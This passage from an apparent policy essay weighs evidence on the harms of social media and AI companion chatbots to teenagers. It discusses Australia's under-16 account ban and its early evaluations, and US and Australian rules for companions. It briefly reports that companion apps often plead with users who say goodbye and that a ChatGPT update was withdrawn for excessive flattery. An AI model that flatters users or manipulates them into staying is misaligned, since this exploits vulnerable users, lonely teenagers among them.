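Some of the citations were poor. The APA wrote that infinite scroll is particularly risky for young people because they are worse than adults at stopping, and cited a study of self-control in Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media. The Surgeon General cited research on online self-harm content to support a claim that such content can normalise self-harm, but left out that the same research found the platforms "commonly supportive". Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski think the National Academies handled the evidence most carefully. Przybylski is a prominent sceptic and the National Academies' report is the closest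 to his own view, but anyone can check the citation errors.

### Who has to prove what

Much of the disagreement is about which claim needs proof. The Surgeon General asked whether anyone had shown that social media is safe, while the National Academies asked whether anyone had shown that it harms adolescents across the population. When the evidence is weak, the answer to both questions is no.

Suppose a trial estimates that a product makes teenagers 0.05 standard deviations more depressed, with a confidence interval from 0.05 less depressed to 0.15 more, and that a regulator counts anything above 0.10 as serious harm. The trial hasn't shown that the product is harmful or that it's safe, because the interval includes both zero and serious harm. A larger trial with the same estimate and an interval from 0.02 to 0.08 would show that the product does some harm, but that the average harm isn't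 serious.

The amount of evidence needed before giving advice can also depend on how much harm following it could do. The UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025) describes two decisions from 2019. Britain's Chief Medical Officers found too little evidence to say that screens harmed children, and set no time limits. The World Health Organization also had weak evidence, but it advised no screens for babies and at most an hour a day for toddlers, because it found no sign that cutting down would hurt them. Both decisions may have been right, since a toddler loses little by watching less television, while a fifteen-year-old who loses Instagram may also lose touch with friends.

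In *How to Legislate in a Half-Known World*, Mock (2025), policy director of the movement that grew out of Haidt's book, argues that companies should have to prove their products are safe for children, as drug makers do. He points out that American courts let legislatures pass most laws on the basis of "rational speculation", without data. That standard doesn't help lawmakers decide whether a law is wise, and courts apply a much stricter one to laws that restrict fundamental rights such as free speech.

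A company can't prove that its product does no harm, but it can show that the average harm is below a stated limit. If a companion had no effect, a trial with about 1,240 teenagers in each group would have an 80% chance of ruling out an average harm of 0.10 standard deviations. A company with millions of users could afford such a trial, though it might miss serious harm to a few users and any effect on their classmates. AEI's *Regulating social media safety not just complicated but complex* raises another objection, that harm from a platform doesn't follow the simple physical chain of causes behind toy safety. A loose button can choke any toddler, whereas the same chatbot may give two teenagers completely different replies.

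### Why the evidence comes late

A regulator who waits for proof may wait a long time. The UK government's study estimates that research in this field can take four years or more, including over a year to get funding. The academics finished their work in May 2025, but the government didn't publish its summary, *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026), until the following January. The study found no reviews of how time spent with AI chat apps affects adolescents' mental health, and no experiments in which healthy adolescents cut their time on social media to see whether they felt better.

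Products spread much faster than that. Orben writes in *The fight to keep big tech in check* (Nature, 2025) that TikTok had 17.7 million monthly users in Britain within two years of its launch there. In her experience, funders award grants only once worry about a technology is high, and by then politicians want quick answers.

Orben and Cornell University's J. Nathan Matias argue in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025) that this evidence lag sustains itself. In their account, companies spend too little on safety research, which leaves the work to independent scientists who lack money and data. These scientists can't produce causal evidence in time, so governments struggle to regulate. Companies then have even less reason to pay for research that might count against them.

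When safety information about a product is missing and nobody can produce it quickly, a proposed standard called "minimum viable evidence" would require less evidence of harm before researchers and policymakers start testing ways to reduce it. According to the University of Cambridge, the threshold would fall if a company obstructed or failed to support independent research and also kept its own safety tests secret. Panels of experts, members of the public or people affected by the product could set the threshold.

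Suppose fifty families report that a companion app begs their children to stay whenever they say goodbye. Their reports might justify a trial in which half of the app's users get a version that doesn't beg, even though the reports can't show that the app makes teenagers depressed. The trial would test a remedy, and if those users ended up less lonely than the rest, it would also provide evidence that the begging had done harm.

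Orben and Matias also want public registries where people can report harms. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* develops this into a list of possible harms that would move up or down as evidence came in. The list would be a poor guide to how common a harm is, because people will report more after a news story. But researchers would mainly use it to choose what to study next, so a false alarm would waste some research money without taking a product away from anyone.

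In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a similar argument about AI in general. They warn that governments that demand strong evidence before any regulation may block the rules that would produce it. They also argue that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay action. One paper they criticize, by 17 researchers, argues that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of risk. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because making a company publish its safety tests commits a government to much less than banning its product.

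The main danger of minimum viable evidence is that politicians will apply its low threshold to bans as well as tests. Panels of people who have been harmed may also set the threshold very low. Rules that set separate thresholds for requiring disclosure, starting a trial and restricting a product would reduce both problems.

### Mistakes that AI research could repeat

Faster research won't help much if it repeats the faults of the slower kind. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 prominent reviews of research on technology and young people's mental health, and describe five kinds of error:

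- **Questions:** researchers treated technology as the single cause of a trend, although much else had changed at the same time.
- **Measures:** they counted hours of screen time, which treats an hour of video calls with a grandparent the same as an hour of self-harm videos.
- **Samples:** they mostly studied teenagers in rich countries, and often missed minorities there.
- **Methods:** they drew causal conclusions from correlations, and few protected their results against trying many analyses and reporting the best one.
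- **Advice:** scientists and journalists exaggerated the findings, and policymakers acted on the exaggerated versions.

Of the 12 systematic reviews in the group, 11 assessed the quality of the studies they covered, but only four accounted for it in their main findings. This matters because two of the reviews reported that effects became smaller or more consistent as study quality rose.

Mansfield and colleagues think that counting hours would be an even worse measure for AI than for social media, because AI will be part of most of the apps that children use. They want researchers first to find out what young people do with AI, then to define the exact effect they want to estimate, and eventually to run randomised trials. Users could donate their own data, which many privacy laws entitle them to obtain, and independent teams could continuously update reviews of the evidence.

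Orben and Matias would start testing remedies before the early exploratory work is finished. Finishing that work first would give a more reliable estimate, because a trial designed too early may test the wrong thing. But if the exploratory work and the trial took four years each, a child who was ten at the start would be eighteen at the end. Researchers can interview teenagers about AI companions while they test a small change to one app, and a mistake in that test would do little harm.

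### What restrictions take away

Restrictions can also remove benefits. Mansfield and colleagues oppose blanket age and time limits, partly because they think the evidence for them is too weak. They cite research in which social media improved wellbeing among LGBTQ young people and helped Black teenagers develop a positive identity. In a survey cited in the UK government's study, 68% of British children aged 8 to 17 said social media usually or always made them feel closer to their friends. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on evidence on benefits and harms of social media*, Margarita Panayiotou, one of the researchers on the Manchester study, warns that bans may reduce the support young people get from social media, push them towards unregulated services and take responsibility away from the companies.

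The same could happen with companions. A boy who can't tell his parents that he is gay may have told a chatbot, and an age limit could leave him with nobody to confide in or lead him to an app with no safeguards.

One reply is that the evidence for benefits is no stronger than the evidence for harm. The 68% figure comes from children's reports about themselves, and sceptics rightly distrust the same kind of evidence when a girl blames Instagram for her unhappiness. In the companion trials, people often felt better after a conversation, but the relief didn't build up. Another reply is that a regulator can restrict features instead of access. The boy could still confide in a chatbot that was barred from flattering him or pleading with him to stay.

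Mock would also write a review date into each law and fund an evaluation. That would make mistakes easier to correct, but the boy would still be without his confidant until the review.

### When acting pays

Suppose a restriction on companions has downsides of 2 units, including any comfort it takes away, and would prevent 10 units of harm if companions are harmful. If the probability that they are harmful is *p*, the restriction prevents 10*p* units of harm on average. This is greater than the downsides when *p* is above 2/10, or 20%.

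Few restrictions prevent all of a harm, so the general rule is to act when the probability of the harm exceeds the restriction's cost ÷ (size of the harm × share of the harm prevented).

| Cost | Harm | Share of harm prevented | Act if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 40 | 100% | 5% |
| 5 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 15% | Never worth acting |

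The forecaster's 22% chance of harm is enough to act on in the first two rows but not in the others. Haidt and Rausch's standard, that harm should be more likely than not, is correct only when the measure's burden is half of the harm prevented, as in the third row. It is too strict for a light measure against a grave harm and too lenient for a burdensome measure that barely works. The share of harm a measure would prevent may be the hardest number to estimate. If some teenagers get around an age check, the restriction prevents less harm but still burdens those who obey it.

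### When waiting pays

A government can also wait for a study before deciding. Suppose that the harm of 10 and the cost of 2 are spread evenly over five years. Companions, if harmful, then do 2 units of harm in each year without a restriction, and a restriction costs 0.4 units a year. Suppose also that the restriction prevents all of the harm, that the probability of harm is 30%, and that the study will settle whether companions are harmful. The table shows the average loss from each policy.

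| Policy | Study takes 1 year | Study takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Restrict now and for all five years | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Wait, then restrict if the study finds harm | 1.08 | 2.52 |
| Restrict now, then lift if the study finds no harm | 0.88 | 1.72 |

If the government waits a year and companions are harmful, it loses 2 units in the first year and another 1.6 over four years of restriction, for a total of 3.6. There is a 30% chance of this, so the average loss is 1.08. Waiting a year is therefore much better than an irreversible restriction. Waiting four years is worse, because most of the harm happens before the government learns whether companions are harmful.

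A restriction that the government can lift is best in both columns, but only if the government does lift it when it proves unnecessary. Mock concedes that American laws often stay in force long after they stop being useful. With a one-year study, restricting first is better than waiting only if lawmakers are at least 82% likely to remove a restriction that proved unnecessary. Few people would be that confident that lawmakers would repeal a law meant to protect children.

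Harm can be hard to reverse too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that poor mental health that has developed over years of using a platform may not improve when the person stops. If 6 of the 10 units of harm came in the first year and were permanent, waiting a year would lose 2.28 units on average, which is more than the permanent restriction loses.

Restricting everyone at once could also make the study impossible, because there would be no users left to compare with non-users. A government could avoid this by restricting companions in randomly chosen regions a year before the others. It would get some of the protection immediately and learn whether the restriction works.

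### Findings that could outlast a model

These calculations assume that the study's answer will still be true when it arrives. Most companion trials have lasted four weeks or less, and the longest follow-ups about a year, but Matias says technology products change daily or weekly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the update had made the chatbot too flattering. People in a four-week trial that month could have used noticeably different companions under the same name. Journal publication adds to the delay. For example, the survey of adult Character.AI users reached a journal the year after it first appeared.

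A bigger trial doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the effects of different models vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.10. A trial of one model with 2,200 people in each group would measure that model's effect to within about 0.03. But if researchers used the result to predict the next model's effect, they would typically be off by about 0.14, and even an infinitely large trial of the same model would barely reduce that error. If they divided the same people among five models, the error would fall to about 0.11, and they would also learn how much models differ.

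Findings about people should last longer than findings about products. As models change, lonely people will probably still turn to chatbots more than others do. An hour spent with a companion will still be an hour not spent with friends or asleep, although a more engaging model might take up more hours. Trials of a single feature, such as flattery, may also stay useful.

Results about how often an app mishandles a suicidal message will go out of date soonest, because the company can fix that problem in its next update or bring it back in the one after. A regulator who relies on such results should require a new test after every major release.

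## What happened after governments restricted access

Australia restricted social media while researchers were still arguing about whether it is harmful. Since 10 December 2025, ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. A company that systematically fails to do so faces a fine of up to A$49.5 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Children and parents face no penalty. The law covers only accounts, so a twelve-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in.

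### Most children kept using the platforms

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a University of Newcastle study in the BMJ, surveyed 408 Australians aged 12 to 16 just before the age limit began and again about three months later. The share who had used a restricted platform in the past week fell from 95% to 86% among 12- and 13-year-olds, and from 98% to 89% among 14- and 15-year-olds. Those still using the platforms at the second survey mostly did so through their own accounts.

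The main analysis compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over. If the law worked, daily use should jump at the sixteenth birthday. The researchers found no clear jump, but only 87 participants were close enough to that birthday to include. The interval around the estimated gap in daily use ran from 92 percentage points in one direction to 83 in the other, which rules out almost nothing. The researchers had planned to detect a gap of 45 points, and they acknowledge that the study was too small. The Sky News headline *'Worrying' study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* (2026) therefore overstates the result.

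A cruder comparison suggests that the law did have some effect. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, a relative change of 18 points. When the researchers asked about each restricted platform by name, however, daily use fell by 12 points in the younger group and 4 in the older one, a relative change of only 8 points. Before the law, the older group also reported more daily use of restricted platforms than of social media in general, perhaps because some teenagers don't think of YouTube as social media. The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to the law. For example, Australians can start learning to drive at 16.

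The regulator's survey is larger and covers younger children. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15, and from their parents, before the limit began and three months after.

| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
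| Child uses messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Child plays online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Child thinks most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent doesn't know that their child uses social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The last row covers only parents whose children had used social media. There was no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots or social media.

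About 13% of the children had an account before the limit and none afterwards. Most of them kept using the platforms without an account, and only 3% of all the children had given up both. Another 5% had an account they hadn't had before.

Few children needed elaborate workarounds to stay on the platforms. Of those who still had accounts, half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. Only 7% mentioned using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

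Later figures are no more encouraging. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a JAMA Pediatrics survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Although 57 had lost an account, 105 had kept or created at least one. They reported spending about as much time on social media each day as a different group had in February 2024.

Companies prefer to report how many accounts they have removed. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta barred about 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year. Across all platforms, companies had removed about 4.7 million accounts within a few months, according to Social Media Today. But the published plan for the official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, puts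 the number of young people who lost accounts at about 1.2 million, which would be about four accounts each. Some children had several accounts and can open more, so companies can remove a very large number of accounts while most children are still online.

### Why this can't show whether social media is harmful

After three months, most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65% thought that the limit had not affected them. These reports provide almost no evidence either way about whether social media is harmful.

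If children's answers in the two surveys correlate at 0.5, a survey of 803 children has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.12 standard deviations at the regulator's strict significance level. The share of children using restricted platforms fell by only 4.4 percentage points. To change the average by 0.12, each child who stopped would have had to improve by about 2.7 standard deviations. That is more than ten times the 0.25 that May and colleagues found by pooling small trials of cutting down or quitting.

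A child who loses her account but still watches videos might benefit, because nobody can message her or comment on her posts. But the share of children with accounts fell by a net of about 10 percentage points, so even if everyone who lost an account benefited, each would have to improve by 1.2 standard deviations.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that social media does substantial harm. With so little change in use, a survey showing no change in wellbeing was very likely whether or not it does, so she should stay at about 50%. If nearly every child had stopped using social media, the same result might have been 20% likely if social media were harmful and 95% likely if it weren't, and her estimate should have dropped to about 17%.

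The law's effect on wellbeing is a useful test only if several things happen first. Platforms have to check ages, the checks have to work, and children who lose their accounts have to use social media less and replace it with something better for them. By March 2026, platforms in Australia were mostly not checking ages. The eSafety Commissioner's report acknowledges this and concludes that nobody can yet judge whether the policy will achieve its aims.

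Better enforcement would make an effect easier to detect, but a small one could still be missed. If all the children in the three-month survey had given up the platforms, and each had gained the 0.06 standard deviations that adults gained by leaving Facebook, the average would have risen by about 0.05. Detecting that would take roughly the regulator's full sample of 4,121 families. Even with that sample, the law took effect across the country on the same day, so the survey has no comparison group of Australian children who weren't subject to it. Without one, a change in the children's mood might be due to the start of a new school year.

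The regulator plans to compare children who kept their accounts with those who lost them. This brings back the problem of confounding, because children don't keep or lose their accounts at random. A girl who looks 17 is more likely to pass a face check, and girls who go through puberty early are more prone to depression anyway. If the girls who kept their accounts were more depressed, Instagram might not be the reason.

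The evaluation was still better planned than for most laws. The regulator surveyed families before the limit began and scheduled further surveys for June and July 2026, the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. It works with Stanford University's Social Media Lab and will use phone tracking and administrative records as well as questionnaires. An independent review is due within two years of the law's start. Barnes and colleagues also planned a second follow-up for December 2026.

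### The defence, the critics and the countries that followed

Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, says the limit is meant to produce long-term cultural change, not immediate results. MLex (2026) reports that she also cited a 20% fall in the number of under-16s with accounts, which appears to be the relative size of the same fall from 52.4% to 42.1%. The government compares the limit to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026).

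The cultural argument has some support. Fewer children now think everyone their age uses social media, and the share who think those without it are missing out fell from 43% to 36%. If fear of missing out keeps teenagers on Instagram, as Bursztyn and colleagues found among American students, a change in what children believe about their classmates could matter more than the number of accounts removed. But beliefs have changed much more than behaviour, and they may change back when children notice their friends are still online.

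Critics think the results were predictable. Before the limit began, a survey found that most young Australians intended to keep using social media anyway. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, concludes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association* that "a simple ban is ineffective". Louise Holly of the University of Geneva thinks other countries should pause before copying Australia. But she blames the platforms, because the law was supposed to change their behaviour rather than children's.

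Both sides are partly right. Weak enforcement is evidence about age limits, though not about whether Instagram harms girls, because a government choosing a policy has to consider the enforcement it will probably get. The number of children using restricted platforms fell by about 5%. A law that prevents 5% of a harm of 10 units is worth having only if it does less than 0.5 units of harm itself, however certain the original harm is. The restrictions may already be doing some harm, since more parents don't know what their children are doing online. Perhaps these parents assume that the law has dealt with the problem, or their children have started to hide what they do.

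Enforcement may improve. Australia's government announced plans in June to double the maximum fine, and in October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said it would take five platforms to court, according to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026). Reddit is challenging the law in the country's highest court. Age checks that change behaviour also have a precedent in Britain. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that visits to pornographic websites there fell by 30% to 50% after age checks became compulsory, although VPN subscriptions also surged.

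Other governments didn't wait to see whether Australia's ban worked. Malaysia announced a planned ban in November 2025, before Australia's had begun. France's National Assembly voted for an age limit of 15 in January 2026, seven weeks after Australia's ban began. Britain announced a limit of 16 in June, the same month the BMJ published the Newcastle study. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) also lists Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye, and Barnes and colleagues mention proposals in Denmark, Slovenia and Poland.

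None of this is evidence that limits work, but the different dates and ages could provide some. If France enforces a limit at 15 and Britain enforces one at 16, researchers can compare how the mood of fifteen-year-olds changes in the two countries. They would need to ask the same questions in both, starting before either law takes effect.

### Rules for AI companions

Unlike the restrictions on social media, most American state rules on AI companions so far govern what a chatbot does rather than who may use it.

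| Rule | Main requirement | Limits access or design? | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Crisis protocol, break reminders and sexual content limits for known minors | Design | Yearly counts of crisis referrals |
| New York's companion law | Crisis protocol and reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Design | None built in |
| GUARD Act (federal bill) | Age verification and no companions for under-18s | Mostly access | None built in |
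| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Seven companies must answer questions | Neither | The inquiry is itself a study |
| Australian industry codes | Keep sexual and self-harm material from children | Both | No trial, though official surveys ask about chatbots |
| Character.AI's own policy | No open-ended chats for under-18s | Access to one feature | No public study announced |

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Providers must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal messages, including referral to a crisis service. If a provider knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the minor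 to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue.

The words "knows that a user is a minor" matter because a company that never asks may not know. The reminders may also reach few people, since people using text in the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues chatted for an average of 4.4 minutes a day. A boy who chats for six half-hour sessions might never see a reminder, because the law refers to continuing interactions. Someone who chats for three hours without stopping may be the kind of user to worry about, but nobody has shown that a reminder helps him.

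California's yearly reports, which begin in July 2027, won't show whether users are becoming more distressed. If a company's crisis referrals rise from 1,000 to 2,000, its users may be in more distress, it may have become better at detecting distress, or it may have more users. To tell these apart, the state would need to know at least how many users the company has and how accurately it detects distress.

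New York's law has been in force since November 2025 and protects adults as well as children. It requires companies to have a procedure for handling suicidal messages and to tell users, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

The GUARD Act, as two senators introduced it in October 2025, would go much further. It would require chatbot providers to verify every user's age and would ban AI companions for minors. Chatbots would have to disclose every 30 minutes that they aren't human. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. California's governor vetoed a less sweeping restriction that same month, partly because he thought it might lead to a total ban on minors using these products.

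In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companions for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The inquiry doesn't restrict companions, but the agency can demand information that independent researchers can't get. It may be slow, because the agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and its staff didn't publish their report until September 2024.

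Australian codes covering companion chatbots took effect in March 2026. They require providers to keep children from getting sexual content or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and to check users' ages where a service could produce such content. The codes still allow a fourteen-year-old to have a chatbot as a friend.

Some companies have gone further than the law requires. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after reducing daily time limits over a few weeks, but kept other features such as interactive stories. Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. Either company could have tested how losing the feature affected loneliness by removing it from a random half of its teenage users a month before the rest and asking both halves how lonely they were.

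### Age checks

Age checks are the part of Australia's experience that applies most directly to chatbots, because chatbot companies would use much the same technology. They can also guess a user's age from what the user writes, and OpenAI began estimating ages from how people use ChatGPT in January 2026. But users can change how they write, and a seventeen-year-old asking about calculus may be hard to tell from a nineteen-year-old.

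Age checks are most likely to give the wrong result for people close to the age limit. Suppose a face check estimates age correctly on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 years. With a limit at 16, it would wrongly pass about 37% of children aged fifteen and a half, but only 1% of those aged twelve and a half. The eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) found that some platforms let children repeat the same check until they got the result they wanted. With five independent attempts, those shares would rise to 90% and 5%. But the same face would probably produce similar errors each time, so repeating the check would raise the shares by less.

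An imperfect age check could therefore still protect the youngest children, as long as the platform uses it. In the Melbourne study, the estimated harm was largest at ages 12 and 13, so a check that catches twelve-year-olds but misses fifteen-year-olds might prevent much of the harm. Barnes and colleagues also expect more benefit for children who have not started using social media than for those who have to give it up. In *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, Gilbert (2026) reports research that also suggests this. Nobody knows whether younger children are also more vulnerable to AI companions.

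Checking every user's age is a bigger problem for chatbots than for social media. Adults would have to prove their age before asking about a rash or a failing marriage, and some would choose not to ask rather than attach their name to the question.

### Moving to other services

Australian children used Pinterest, Reddit and messaging apps more after the limit began, though the regulator can't tell how much of the increase the law caused. There is no sign that they moved to AI companions. In the Newcastle study, 23% to 40% of each age group thought they were spending less time with companions than before, and only 8% to 12% thought they were spending more.

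This is weak evidence about what a stricter limit would do. Few children left social media, so few had extra time to spend elsewhere. The codes on chatbots also took effect during the regulator's second survey. They could have discouraged some chatbot use while the social media limit encouraged it, leaving no overall change.

Teenagers could probably get around a limit on AI companions more easily than one on social media. A teenager who loses Instagram needs friends to move to another app too, but one who loses Character.AI can switch to another chatbot alone the same day. They would lose their conversation history, which may matter to them. Anyone with the right hardware can also download an open-weight model for free and run it without a provider checking their age.

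For the same reason, a limit on companions is less likely to get easier over time. Students would have less reason to stay on Instagram once half their class had left, but they would find their companions just as good as before, however many classmates gave theirs up.

A ban on companion apps would also miss much of the behaviour it is meant to stop, because many teenagers confide in ChatGPT. A ban that covered ChatGPT would take away homework help too. Legislators can avoid that choice by allowing the chatbot but restricting how it behaves.

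### Changing the replies instead

Social media can be subject to design rules, such as the ban on push notifications during school hours in Meta's settlement with the states. A law on AI companions could go further because the provider's own model writes every reply. It could bar chatbots from pleading with users who say goodbye, claiming to have feelings, or discouraging users from seeing friends.

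Regulators can also check compliance with such a rule without surveying teenagers. Every month, they could repeat the audit of how companion apps reply when users say goodbye, with 200 simulated goodbyes per app. If an app's true rate of manipulative replies were 37%, the average in the original audit, the result would usually fall between 30% and 44%, so a drop to 5% would be obvious within a day of testing. By contrast, Australia needed a national survey to discover that half of the children with accounts had never faced an age check.

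A chatbot that stopped pleading with users might still keep them talking in other ways. Providers will tune their products to pass whatever test the regulator uses, so the regulator would have to vary the test and occasionally check real conversations. A general rule against "manipulation" would be hard to enforce, because a friend who says "I'll miss you" isn't necessarily manipulating anyone.

I still expect design rules to achieve more than access limits for teenagers who use the big chatbots, and age limits to be more useful for children of ten or eleven. Design rules let a lonely boy keep talking to a mainstream chatbot, so he has less reason to look for an unregulated app. They do much less about displacement, since a chatbot that never pleads with him to stay can still take up his whole evening.

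They are also much easier to test. California requires a reminder at least every three hours, while the GUARD Act would require one every half hour, and neither number comes from a trial. A company could comply with California's law while randomly assigning users to get a reminder every 30 minutes, every hour or every three hours. It could compare how long users in each group chat, how lonely they feel and how often they see their friends. Legislators could require that comparison in the same law that requires the reminder.
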